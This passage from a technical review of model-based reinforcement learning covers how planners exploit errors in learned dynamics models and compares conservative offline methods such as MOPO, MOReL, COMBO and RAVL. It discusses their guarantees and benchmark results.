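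On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of a leading model-free method within 100 trials. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 125 times less data than that method and 8 times less than a more data-efficient one. A Gaussian process was slightly better on the cart and pole, but was too slow to run on the three larger tasks. Among the network models, ensembles of probabilistic networks generally did best, and a single network that predicted one outcome did worst.

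Both comparisons suggest that an expressive model is much more useful when the planner also has an estimate of the model's uncertainty. They do not measure exploitation directly. A single network trained on little data may predict badly, and a controller using it could fail even if it did not seek out the network's errors. Both methods also kept collecting data, so data from their planners' mistakes went into the next training set.

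### When a more accurate model controls worse

Designers normally train a dynamics model to predict the next state, hoping that better predictions will give better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model gives to what happened) and control by the reward a PETS controller earned with the model.

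Researchers trained 1,000 models for the cart-pole task and 2,400 for half-cheetah. They measured the likelihood each model assigned to three kinds of data, which were expert trajectories, data from the controller's own learning, and points covering the whole range of states and actions. On expert data, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with wide scatter. The relationship weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and with full coverage there was no clear trend. A model can therefore be accurate on average across all states and actions but inaccurate on the few movements the task depends on.

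Prediction error and reward also diverged during training. Lambert and colleagues trained models of the cart and pole on data covering the full range, and ran the controller after every pass through the data. With probabilistic networks, reward peaked and then declined, while error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes. Stopping training at the lowest held-out error would have produced a worse controller than stopping at the peak in reward.

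In their most direct demonstration, they attacked a trained network that earned a reward of 176, searching for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned 98 and had a slightly higher likelihood than the original. Its plans looked much like the original's except at a peak around the twenty-fifth step. Likelihood is an average over all the recorded steps, so a small change at one critical step barely affects it.

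This experiment shows that accurate models that control poorly exist close to good ones. It doesn't show how often ordinary training finds them, because Lambert and colleagues searched for one deliberately. They also measured that model's reward over only five trials. Still, the result explains why low test error gave little protection in the planning experiments of Tian and colleagues described earlier.

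One remedy is to give more weight to the transitions that matter. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example by its closeness to an expert's trajectory, which improved control when data were scarce. Training only on points very near the trajectory made control worse, because the model had no information about small deviations from it. The method also requires an expert trajectory, which a designer usually lacks before solving the task.

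### Prediction errors in models that use images

A more accurate model can also fail to improve control because the controller gathers its own data. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five model designs on seven simulated tasks in which the controller saw only camera images. Four designs predicted future images and rewards, and one predicted only rewards. The same planner used all of them.

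The researchers first let each model collect its own data. They then pooled the data from all the runs and retrained every design on it, so that differences in exploration no longer mattered. In another experiment, they reduced the capacity of two designs in several steps to make their predictions worse, and again let each version collect its own data. One design, the pixel model, predicts each image from earlier images. The other, the latent model, predicts a compressed internal state and reconstructs the image from it.

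The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction error and the controller's score. A negative correlation means the controller tended to score higher with more accurate models.

| Task | Same data: reward error | Own data, pixel model: image error | Own data, pixel model: reward error | Own data, latent model: image error | Own data, latent model: reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
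| Cheetah run | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −0.53 | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.86 | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Walker walk | −0.61 | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.62 | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| Finger spin | −0.47 | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Ball in cup | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

When all designs learned from the same data, lower reward error went with higher scores on five of the seven tasks. Babaeizadeh and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but each task's correlation is based on only five designs. With five points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for cheetah run is. On ball in cup, every design scored close to the maximum, so the correlation means little. The scores are also the 90th percentile of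 100 test episodes, which hides the worst failures and seriously limits what the results can show about exploitation.

When the models collected their own data, lower image error mostly went with higher scores, but in ten of the fourteen cases higher reward error also went with higher scores. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest that some errors help exploration. If a model overrates an unfamiliar action, the controller tries it and may find something better than anything in the data so far. A model that fits its data closely may keep the controller among familiar states. One such design did poorly on walker walk with its own data but had the highest score of all on the shared data.

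The optimism that causes exploitation can also help a controller that is still collecting data, but not one with a fixed dataset. The model that scores best on a benchmark that allows exploration may therefore not be the safest one offline.

In the experiments with reduced capacity, smaller models predicted images less well and, on several tasks, led to worse control. These results do not support the idea that a smaller dynamics model is safer, and they agree with the earlier finding that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. However, they do not measure how exploitation changes with size. That would require comparing the predicted and true scores of the plans each model chose, whereas Babaeizadeh and colleagues compared true scores with average prediction error.

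### Models that keep only what decisions need

If accuracy on irrelevant details doesn't improve control, a model could leave them out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. It uses the Bellman update, the basic step in computing a value function. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

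new value of s = average over π's actions a of [ reward(s, a) + g × expected v(next state) ].

Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. A model can then mispredict the next state as long as it gets the expected value of that state right. For example, a robot arm's model need not predict a lamp flickering in the background of the camera image, because the lamp doesn't affect the return.

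The sizes of the set of policies and the set of functions determine how much the model may leave out. If there are 100 possible next states, the dynamics for one state and action consist of 99 free probabilities, since all 100 must add up to one. Matching the expected value of five functions imposes only five conditions on these probabilities, so many different models qualify. If the set of functions contains every possible function and the policies between them try every action in every state, only the true dynamics qualify.

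Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should use it for what planning needs, and that simpler models can then perform as well as more complex ones. They also think this principle helps explain several successful systems, including MuZero, which plays board games and video games by planning in a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises conventional training for ignoring the model's purpose, since the model may then use capacity on irrelevant parts of the environment.

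A model built for one task may be wrong for the next. Suppose a push leaves a block one centimetre to the left or right of a mark, with equal probability, and the reward is minus the distance in centimetres. A model that always predicts the left-hand outcome is value equivalent for this task, because both outcomes are worth −1. If the mark is then moved one centimetre to the left, the model predicts a reward of 0. The true average is still −1, because the block ends up either on the mark or two centimetres away. The model's error, which was harmless in the original task, now makes the push look better than it is.

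An ordinary dynamics model carries over to new tasks, which Chua and colleagues count among the main attractions of model-based learning. A value-equivalent model can be simpler, but it loses some of this ability to transfer. A designer can recover some of it by adding functions from many tasks to the set that defines equivalence, but each addition leaves the model less freedom to simplify.

Value equivalence doesn't prevent exploitation on the original task either. The definition covers a chosen set of policies, and the planner may find a policy outside that set. A model fitted to finite data will also satisfy the definition only approximately, and mostly where it has data.

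In practice, rewards alone may also give a network too little information to learn from. In experiments by Babaeizadeh and colleagues, the design that predicted only rewards scored 217 on cheetah run with the shared data, against 503 for the best design that also predicted images. On walker walk the scores were 300 and 731. When they made the latent model predict a smaller part of each image, its performance fell, although it still received the whole image as input. Predicting only rewards is cruder than value equivalence, which also requires the model to preserve the expected value of the next state. Even so, predicting details that don't directly affect the reward evidently helped these networks learn the ones that do.

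### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict in classifiers

The examples so far do not show whether the trade-off is inherent or results from limited data and imperfect training. Researchers have studied a similar question for image classifiers, where the trade-off is between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on images that an attacker has altered.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict can be inherent. They constructed a problem in which every example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise, and there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the correct sign 99.9% of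 the time.

An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.06 can make them look exactly like those of the opposite label. A classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, but one that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because the shift is too small to reverse that feature.

A better classifier cannot avoid this conflict. After the attack, most examples look like the 5% of ordinary examples in which the strong feature is wrong. To be 99% accurate on ordinary data, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least 80% of those cases, which limits its accuracy under attack to at most 19%. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the problem rather than the training.

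A dynamics model could have a similar trade-off if it relied on many weak regularities in the old controller's behaviour. These would improve its predictions on the recorded data, but they could all fail at once if a planner chose new actions.

Yang and colleagues replied in 2020, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, that in several standard datasets of real images, images from different classes are further apart than twice the change an attacker is usually allowed to make. A classifier for these datasets can therefore be both accurate and robust, at least in principle. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member, so altering an image by less than half the gap between the classes cannot change the answer. They concluded that the conflict seen in practice comes from training methods. Their argument does not contradict the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, in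 which the two classes overlap, and it doesn't provide a way to learn such a classifier from a limited sample.

A planner cannot exploit a dynamics model that matches the true dynamics exactly. Accuracy and safety are therefore compatible in principle, and any conflict between them comes from having to choose a model using finite data.

Limiting the number of parameters is not necessarily a good way to make that choice. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, published in 2021, Bubeck and Sellke studied how steep a model must be if it fits noisy data closely. Steepness here means the largest change in output per unit change in input. For n data points with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved under certain conditions that the steepness must be at least about

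√(n × d / p).

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n points, but roughly n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is how many numbers each input contains. Suppose the arm has 100,000 recorded transitions and each input consists of 27 numbers. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 100,000 parameters could fit the records, but its steepest slope would have to be about five times that of a smooth fit with 2.7 million parameters.

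The steepness of a model's predictions limits how far a predicted score can depart from the nearest record. If the predicted score can change by at most 2 points per centimetre, a push one centimetre from a recorded one can be predicted to score at most 2 points more, including both the real difference and the model's error. A small network that has to bend sharply to fit its data allows larger changes over the same distance, so a planner could exploit larger errors close to the recorded pushes.

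The theorem gives only a necessary condition. A large network can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will make it so. The proof also assumes that the data are spread over many dimensions, whereas a robot's records often follow a few repeated movements, which would lower the effective value of d. Smoothness is also the wrong assumption at a contact, where the true dynamics change abruptly. A model forced to be smooth there would fit poorly, as the Gaussian process did.

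### Why broad competence requires an accurate model

Making the model cruder to avoid exploitation may cost the controller its ability to handle a wide range of tasks. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully and receives goals of up to n sequential steps, sometimes with a choice between two sequences. Let f be its failure rate, so that its chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − f times the best possible.

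The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out the environment's dynamics from them. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) ).

The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting a certain outcome at most 30 times in 100 attempts and getting it more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, which shows whether the outcome's probability is above or below about 30%. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows the range.

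With f = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for an outcome that happens half the time is at most 0.07. The bound tightens as the sequence of goals gets longer, even if the agent fails often. An agent that is good at many long tasks must therefore have learned accurate dynamics in some form, even if its designer didn't give it an explicit model.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the same formula allows an error of 0.015, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event. An agent could meet the competence condition of Richens and colleagues on goals of this length and still miss the 1% chance of a slip that halved the true return in the previous section.

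They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned the dynamics. Its choices can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from them. It is therefore long tasks that require an accurate model, and these are also the tasks on which small model errors accumulate.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random trajectories of increasing length. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the dynamics recovered from their choices became more accurate, at about the rate in the formula. Accuracy improved even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

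The theorem is an argument against solving the problem with a narrow model, and it is consistent with the limits of value equivalence. A model can omit a great deal if it serves one task, but less as the range of tasks grows. The theorem doesn't show that the model must have many parameters. It also assumes a finite, fully observed world in which the agent is already competent, so it doesn't address how to predict situations that the data don't cover.

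### Bounding the predictions without shrinking the network

A designer can also keep a large network and limit only how extreme its predictions can become. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) does this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside a network. The method needs stable predictions because it uses rollouts of several hundred steps, for reasons that a later section explains.

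Their network predicts the change in the state. It first computes k internal features from the state and action, and layer normalisation then rescales these so that the list of features, treated as a vector, always has length √k. The network next sets negative features to zero, which cannot make the vector longer. Finally, it multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W. If ‖W‖ is the most by which this matrix can stretch a vector, then

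size of predicted change in one step ≤ √k × ‖W‖

and after H steps the average prediction is at most H × √k × ‖W‖ from where it started.

Without layer normalisation, a network's output can grow with its input. If the predicted change is 20% of the current state's size, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and is about 9,100 times its original size after 50 steps. Each prediction moves the state further from the training data, where the model predicts an even larger change. Layer normalisation limits each change to the same maximum size, however extreme the state, so the drift can grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

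Ni and colleagues compared models with and without layer normalisation on half-cheetah, using 200 rollouts for each. Without it, the size of the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps, and the prediction error rose sharply. With it, the predicted states stayed bounded and the predicted rewards were more stable. In this case, layer normalisation reduced runaway extrapolation without reducing the number of features in the network, which could still fit complicated behaviour within the recorded range.

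The bound limits the size of a prediction, but a prediction within it can still be wrong. If the largest possible change is five centimetres per step, the model can still predict a five-centimetre slide for a push that would leave the block in place, and a planner can still choose that push. Training will also make the weights W large if the records contain large changes, which loosens the bound everywhere. Ni and colleagues therefore combine layer normalisation with a second safeguard, ending each rollout when the predictions of their ensemble's networks differ by more than they ever do on the recorded data.

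## Penalising predictions the model is unsure of

A designer can also leave the model as it is and lower the score of plans that depend on its uncertain predictions. This form of conservatism matters most in offline learning, where no new data can correct the model.

The standard example is MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, took MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short rollouts from recorded states, and changed the reward:

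penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about taking action a in state s, and λ is a coefficient that the designer sets. The method then works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the fixed dataset. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state and the reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and run the current policy in the model, usually for one or five steps.
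3. Subtract λ × u from the predicted reward at every step.
4. Train the policy and its value function on these rollouts and a small share of real data, then return to the second step.

The policy can still choose an unfamiliar action, such as a push that the arm has never made, if the action's predicted advantage is larger than its penalty.

### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and u never understates the total variation distance between the model and reality, then a policy's penalised return cannot exceed its true return. Yu, Thomas and colleagues prove this by replacing the model with reality one step at a time.

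1. Let W(j) be the policy's expected return if the model generates the first j transitions and reality generates the rest. W(0) is then the true return, and W(j) approaches the predicted return as j grows.
2. W(j) and W(j + 1) differ in a single transition. Reality supplies the next state in the first case and the model supplies it in the second, and everything afterwards is real. The difference is therefore gʲ⁺¹ times the average of G, where G is the expected true value of the model's next state minus that of the real next state.
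3. Adding up these differences shows that the predicted return exceeds the true return by g times the discounted sum of G along the policy's path in the model.
4. True values lie between 0 and the effective horizon h. Moving a share u of the probability to other states can change the expected value by at most h × u, so G is at most h × u.

Setting λ = g × h therefore subtracts at least as much from each reward as the model's error can have added:

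true return ≥ discounted sum of [ reward − λ × u ] = penalised return.

The policy that maximises the right-hand side comes with a guarantee. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the path that a policy π follows in the model. Then for every policy π,

true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × U(π).

The learned policy's true return is at least its penalised return, which is at least π's penalised return because the optimiser chose the policy with the highest penalised return. The penalty subtracts λ × U(π) from π's predicted return. That prediction may already be too low by the same amount, which is why the factor of two appears.

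The guarantee shows the trade-off between generalising and resisting exploitation. The old controller stays close to its own data, so its U should be small, and the learned policy should do about as well or better. A policy that moves further from the data may have a higher return, but the guarantee weakens as its path gets more uncertain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical coefficient is 99. If u is 0.0001 at every step of π's path, the learned policy falls short of π by at most 2 points out of a possible 100. If u is 0.01 at every step, the permitted shortfall is 198 points, which is more than the possible 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee can still be useful when π's path includes an occasional uncertain step. If u is 0.05 at the first step and the model is exact from then on, the shortfall is at most 9.9 points.

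This improves on the simulation lemma by counting only the model's errors along π's path, rather than its largest error anywhere. But it requires u to be a valid bound wherever the optimiser might search.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues also give a version in which u measures the distance between the predicted and real next states, so a prediction close to the real state counts as a small error. This version assumes that the true value changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, which they say is generally impossible to verify. The assumption fails at the edge of a table, where a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the block falls.

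### How the coefficient decides between two pushes

Suppose the robot arm can make one of two pushes. The slow push is familiar, with a predicted return of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The fast push is unfamiliar, with a predicted return of 8 and an uncertainty of 2.2. The slow push's true return is 5. The fast push's true return might be 7, slightly below the prediction, or only 3.

| Coefficient λ | Slow push, penalised | Fast push, penalised | Choice | True return if the fast push is worth 7 | True return if it is worth 3 |
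|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | Fast | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | Fast | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | Slow | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | Slow | 5 | 5 |

The choice changes at λ = 1.5. The model may overrate the fast push by 5 points, so λ must be at least 5/2.2, or about 2.3, for the lower bound to hold in both cases. A designer who sets λ that high gives up 2 points if the fast push is in fact good. The records contain no fast pushes, so the designer can't tell from them whether it is.

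Ni and colleagues showed the drawback of a large coefficient in a choice between two slot-machine arms. Their dataset contained only pulls of one arm, which paid out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the other arm as for this one. With a large enough coefficient, the policy always chose the familiar arm, however well the other one paid.

The theory is little help in setting λ in practice. In principle, the discount factor and reward scale would determine its value, but Yu, Thomas and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 5 on the standard benchmark. These values are not directly comparable with the 99 above, because the u they used in practice is not a total variation distance and is not guaranteed to bound the error. They mostly tried λ values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination that performed best in the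 real simulator, which a designer working offline could not do.

With a moderate coefficient, the policy could do much better than the behaviour in its data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues took recordings of a simulated half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle.

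| New direction | Best recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | 839 | −503 |

The policy improved on the recorded episodes at 30 degrees but did worse than the best of them at the larger angles. A penalty can discourage the use of bad predictions, but it cannot make the model accurate in directions where it has little data.

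### Absorbing states, lower values and hostile models

Other conservative methods apply the pessimism elsewhere. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the designer can guarantee that the model's error there is below a threshold. Any unknown combination sends the imagined system to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. In practice, MOReL compares the predictions of four networks and treats a combination as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a set amount.

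MOPO penalises brief risks less than MOReL does. If the arm has to make one doubtful push to get round an obstacle, MOPO subtracts a penalty for that push and lets the plan continue, whereas MOReL ends the plan. The size of the negative reward also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absorbing state with a reward of zero. This is a penalty if the task's rewards are positive, but if the arm's reward is minus the distance between block and mark, zero is the best reward available, and a planner would favour actions the model is unsure of.

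MOReL's guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let T be the step at which the best policy first does so. With plentiful data and perfect planning, the learned policy loses at most about 2h × gᵀ. At a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to 73 points if T is 100, but only 1.3 if T is 500, on a scale from −100 to 100. (Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant that learns it too.)

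Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on every offline method, including pessimistic ones, because none can recover information that was never recorded. With the same discount factor, there are tasks in which the best policy spends only 0.2% of its discounted time on combinations missing from the data, but any policy learned from that data must lose at least 1.1 points. In their experiments on a simulated one-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with the same amount of data from a random one.

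COMBO moves the penalty from the reward to the value function. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, wanted to avoid estimating uncertainty at all. Their training procedure lowers the value of state-action pairs that are common in the policy's rollouts and raises the value of pairs that are common in the data. If each pair has its own entry in a table, the update is

new value = usual update − β × (p − d) / m

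where p is the pair's frequency in the policy's rollouts, d its frequency in the data, m its frequency in the mixture used for training, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the training mixture is half rollouts and half data. A pair that makes up 2% of the rollouts and 0.5% of the data has its value lowered by 1.2β. With the two frequencies exchanged, its value rises by 1.2β. A pair that never occurs in the data has its value lowered by 2β.

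With a large enough β, the average estimated value at the start of the task is a lower bound on the true return. However, the penalty depends on how the policy's behaviour differs from the data, not on whether the model is wrong, so COMBO penalises an unrecorded push even if the model predicts its effect correctly.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the policy against an adversary that changes the model's dynamics to reduce the policy's return in the model. A policy that relies on one optimistic prediction loses its advantage once the adversary changes that prediction.

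Robust decision theory gives these methods a common description. Let M be the set of models that are consistent with the data. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies π the minimum over models m in M of J(π, m)

where J is the expected return. Ni and colleagues describe MOPO and RAMBO as versions of this problem that differ in the set of models they consider and in how strictly they guard against the worst one. MOPO's place in the scheme follows from the proof above. If M contains every model within a distance u of the learned one, the proof applies to each of them, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the worst case over M.

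In the example of the two pushes, M contains one model in which the fast push is worth 7 and another in which it is worth 3. The robust policy chooses the slow push because its value of 5 is better than the fast push's worst case of 3. It makes this choice however unlikely the bad case is, as long as the designer has left that case in M. M must be large enough to contain the true dynamics for the guarantee to apply, but if it is too large, the policy stays with familiar behaviour.

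### From early scores to current standings

The early comparisons used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Over the same 12 datasets, the original scores average 37 for MOPO, 64 for MOReL and 67 for COMBO. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists newer results, in which RAMBO averages 68 and MOPO's average rises to 70, probably because of newer datasets and better tuning. COMBO still averages 67 because the table repeats its 2021 scores. MOBILE, a conservative method from 2023 that also uses ensemble disagreement, averages 80, compared with 76 for EDAC, a strong model-free method.

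By 2026, conservative methods no longer had a clear lead. Ni and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian method that uses no explicit penalty (described in the next section). Across 33 datasets, the Bayesian method performed about as well overall as the leading conservative methods, and it achieved the best results yet on seven. It did best on poor data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

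Penalties nevertheless remain common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents MOPO and MOReL as the typical approaches to offline learning with a model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different policy-training algorithm and applies it to real robots.

### The uncertainty estimate is another proxy

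All of MOPO's guarantees assume that u is at least as large as the model's error. In practice, u comes from networks trained on the same limited data, so it can be wrong where the model is wrong.

For MOPO's original u, Yu, Thomas and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted. This does not measure disagreement between the networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it that way. Chua and colleagues had already found this number to be arbitrary away from the data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Lu and colleagues later tried several other ensemble-based estimates within MOPO.

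Yu, Kumar and colleagues compared MOPO's estimate, u, with the model's actual error on two tasks, the jumping half-cheetah and the robot running at 30 degrees. They fitted a straight line to the relationship and found that u did not predict the error accurately on either task. They suggested that this might be the main reason penalty-based methods did worse than COMBO on these tasks. On the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309 and MOPO scored 4,017.

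An earlier experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues tried several penalties in MOPO, including the model's true error, which they could get from the simulator.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah running | Half-cheetah jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 |
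| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 |

Using the true error as the penalty raised the return by 9% on the running task and lowered it by 5% on the jumping task. It should have made a larger difference if inaccurate uncertainty estimates were the main problem. Having some penalty was important for jumping, but its accuracy seems to have mattered much less.

An optimiser can also exploit uncertainty estimates that are accurate on average. It now maximises the predicted reward minus the penalty, so it favours actions whose reward is greatly overestimated and whose estimated uncertainty is small. The patchy model from an earlier section overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points. If a detector caught nine out of ten of these errors and raised no false alarms, one undetected error would remain per 10,000 options. The chance of meeting no undetected error would then fall to 37% after 10,000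 options, compared with 1,000 without the detector. The optimiser could therefore search ten times as many options at the same risk, but a longer search would still find the errors the detector missed.

Kidambi and colleagues provide the best evidence that disagreement can stay reliable under optimisation. They trained policies for four simulated robots and, throughout training, compared each policy's return in MOReL's pessimistic model with its return in the real simulator. The two rose together, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. Without the absorbing state, performance on three of the robots improved and then often fell within a few hundred training steps. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy over-exploiting the model.

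This tests the lower bound directly, but only for one dataset per robot and one way of training the policy. Much stronger searches may still defeat such a detector. In Tian and colleagues' planning experiments, novelty scores failed to separate bad plans from good ones because the search had made the predicted states look normal.

### Perfect dynamics make the methods fail

If uncertainty penalties work by correcting for model error, they should be unnecessary when the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator while keeping the rest of the training procedure, including its short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in methods such as MOPO and MOBILE become zero, and these methods reduce to the same algorithm.

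The table compares its scores with those of MOBILE using a learned model, and also includes RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues propose. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from everything recorded during its training, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained and a fully trained policy.

| Robot | Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
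|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
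| Walker2d | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average score fell from 97 to 39 with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues call this a complete failure, which is accurate for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and for two of the three Hopper datasets. Half-cheetah scores fell only a little on two datasets and by about a fifth on the third.

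A designer with a perfect simulator would run it for whole episodes and avoid the problem. The experiment is useful because it removes all model error and still produces a collapse. Something else in the procedure must cause the collapse, and the penalties must have been suppressing it.

### Values that training never corrects

The fault lies in how short rollouts interact with the value function. After each imagined step, training applies the Bellman update to Q, the estimated value of taking action a in state s:

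Q(s, a) ← reward + g × Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state, s′. The update corrects the value at s, and takes the value at s′ on trust. Usually this does no harm, because s′ is the starting point of the next step and receives its own update. But a rollout has a last state, and no step begins there.

Suppose the arm's records contain only positions in the left half of the table. Each rollout lasts five steps, and the block can move up to 3 centimetres per step. Whatever the policy does, the block can then get between 12 and 15 centimetres into the right half only at the fifth step. Sims and colleagues use the term *edge-of-reach* states for positions that a rollout can reach at its final step but never earlier. The values of these states affect the training of other states, but training never corrects those values because no rollout continues from there.

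An untrained value may be too high or too low, but the policy chooses actions with high values, so it moves towards actions whose values are too high. The error then spreads backwards. If the value at the end of a five-step rollout is 50 points too high, it can add about 47.5 points to the estimate at the start.

The error can also compound, because a neural network that raises its estimates for one set of states tends to raise them for similar states. For example, if each 1-point increase in the trained values raises the untrained ones by 1.05 points and the discount factor is 0.99, the error grows by about 4% per round. After 500 rounds it is more than 100 million times larger, even though the rewards are correct throughout.

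Sims and colleagues observed growth on this scale when they trained with a learned model and no penalty, with estimated values rising above 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ at every step, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. The model's rewards were also close to the true rewards. On one Walker2d dataset, both averaged 3.96 per step, and on a Hopper dataset the model's rewards averaged 2.37 and the true ones 2.44. The enormous values therefore cannot have come from the policy finding places where the model predicted enormous rewards.

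In a second experiment, Sims and colleagues located the source of the problem more precisely. An agent moved around a plane by adding its action to its position, and the training procedure used these exact dynamics. A full episode lasted 30 steps, but each rollout lasted only 10. Performance improved at first. After about 25 rounds of training, the policy began to move towards states and actions it had not tried, and after about 160 it reached the edge-of-reach states. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward. The problem disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training.

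Their practical remedy, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), trains an ensemble of value functions instead of relying on uncertainty about the dynamics. In each update, it uses the lowest of the ensemble's estimates for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← reward + g × lowest Q(s′, a′) in the ensemble.

The estimates are close together where training has corrected the values, so taking the lowest changes little. They tend to differ at edge-of-reach states. If ten independent estimates have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the lowest is about 69 on average, compared with about 98.5 if the standard deviation is 1. The selection effect that inflates the best of ten noisy scores therefore lowers the estimate here, and does so most where it is least reliable. RAVL also trains its value functions to differ from one another, so that their agreement is more informative.

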